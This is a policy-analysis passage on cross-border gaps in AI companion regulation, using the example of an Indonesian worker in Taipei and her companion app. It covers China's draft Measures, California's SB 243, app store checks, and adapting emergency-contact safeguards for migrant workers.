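Wati is an Indonesian in Taipei, and the company that makes her companion, Mbak Rini, could be anywhere. Suppose first that it is in Shenzhen and sells Mbak Rini only to Indonesians abroad. The Chinese Measures cover services to the public in China, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft left out products aimed at overseas users. Beijing claims Taiwan, but its regulators have no power there. So the company could legally drop the emergency contact and the two-hour reminder from Mbak Rini while keeping both in the version it sells in China.

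If the maker were in California, SB 243 would protect users in that state. Wati would benefit only if the company found it simpler to run one version for everyone. The KIDS Act would not help her even if she were in Paris, because she is an adult.

A worker who moves from Sichuan to Guangdong and uses a Chinese app is covered by every adult protection in the Measures, but a Vietnamese worker in Guangxi whose app comes from Hanoi may not be. Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to extend to providers abroad, because the Measures lack the express wording that China's general rules on generative AI contain. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, read similar wording in the draft as possibly covering services supplied into China from outside.

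Taiwan's consumer and privacy laws might give Wati rights, but a regulator in Taipei has little power over a firm with no office there. It has more power over the app store. China already requires app stores to check companion apps before listing them, and another government could require the same for every companion app offered in its territory, wherever the developer is based. The check could cover whether the safety warnings are in the language the persona speaks and whether the emergency numbers work where the user is.

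Anyone who copied the emergency contact safeguard for workers like Wati would need to change it first. If she names her mother, the alert goes to someone in Java who cannot reach her. If she names her employer, she could lose her job and her permit. A migrants' organisation would be a safer choice, if it answers at night and has agreed not to give her name to the immigration authorities.
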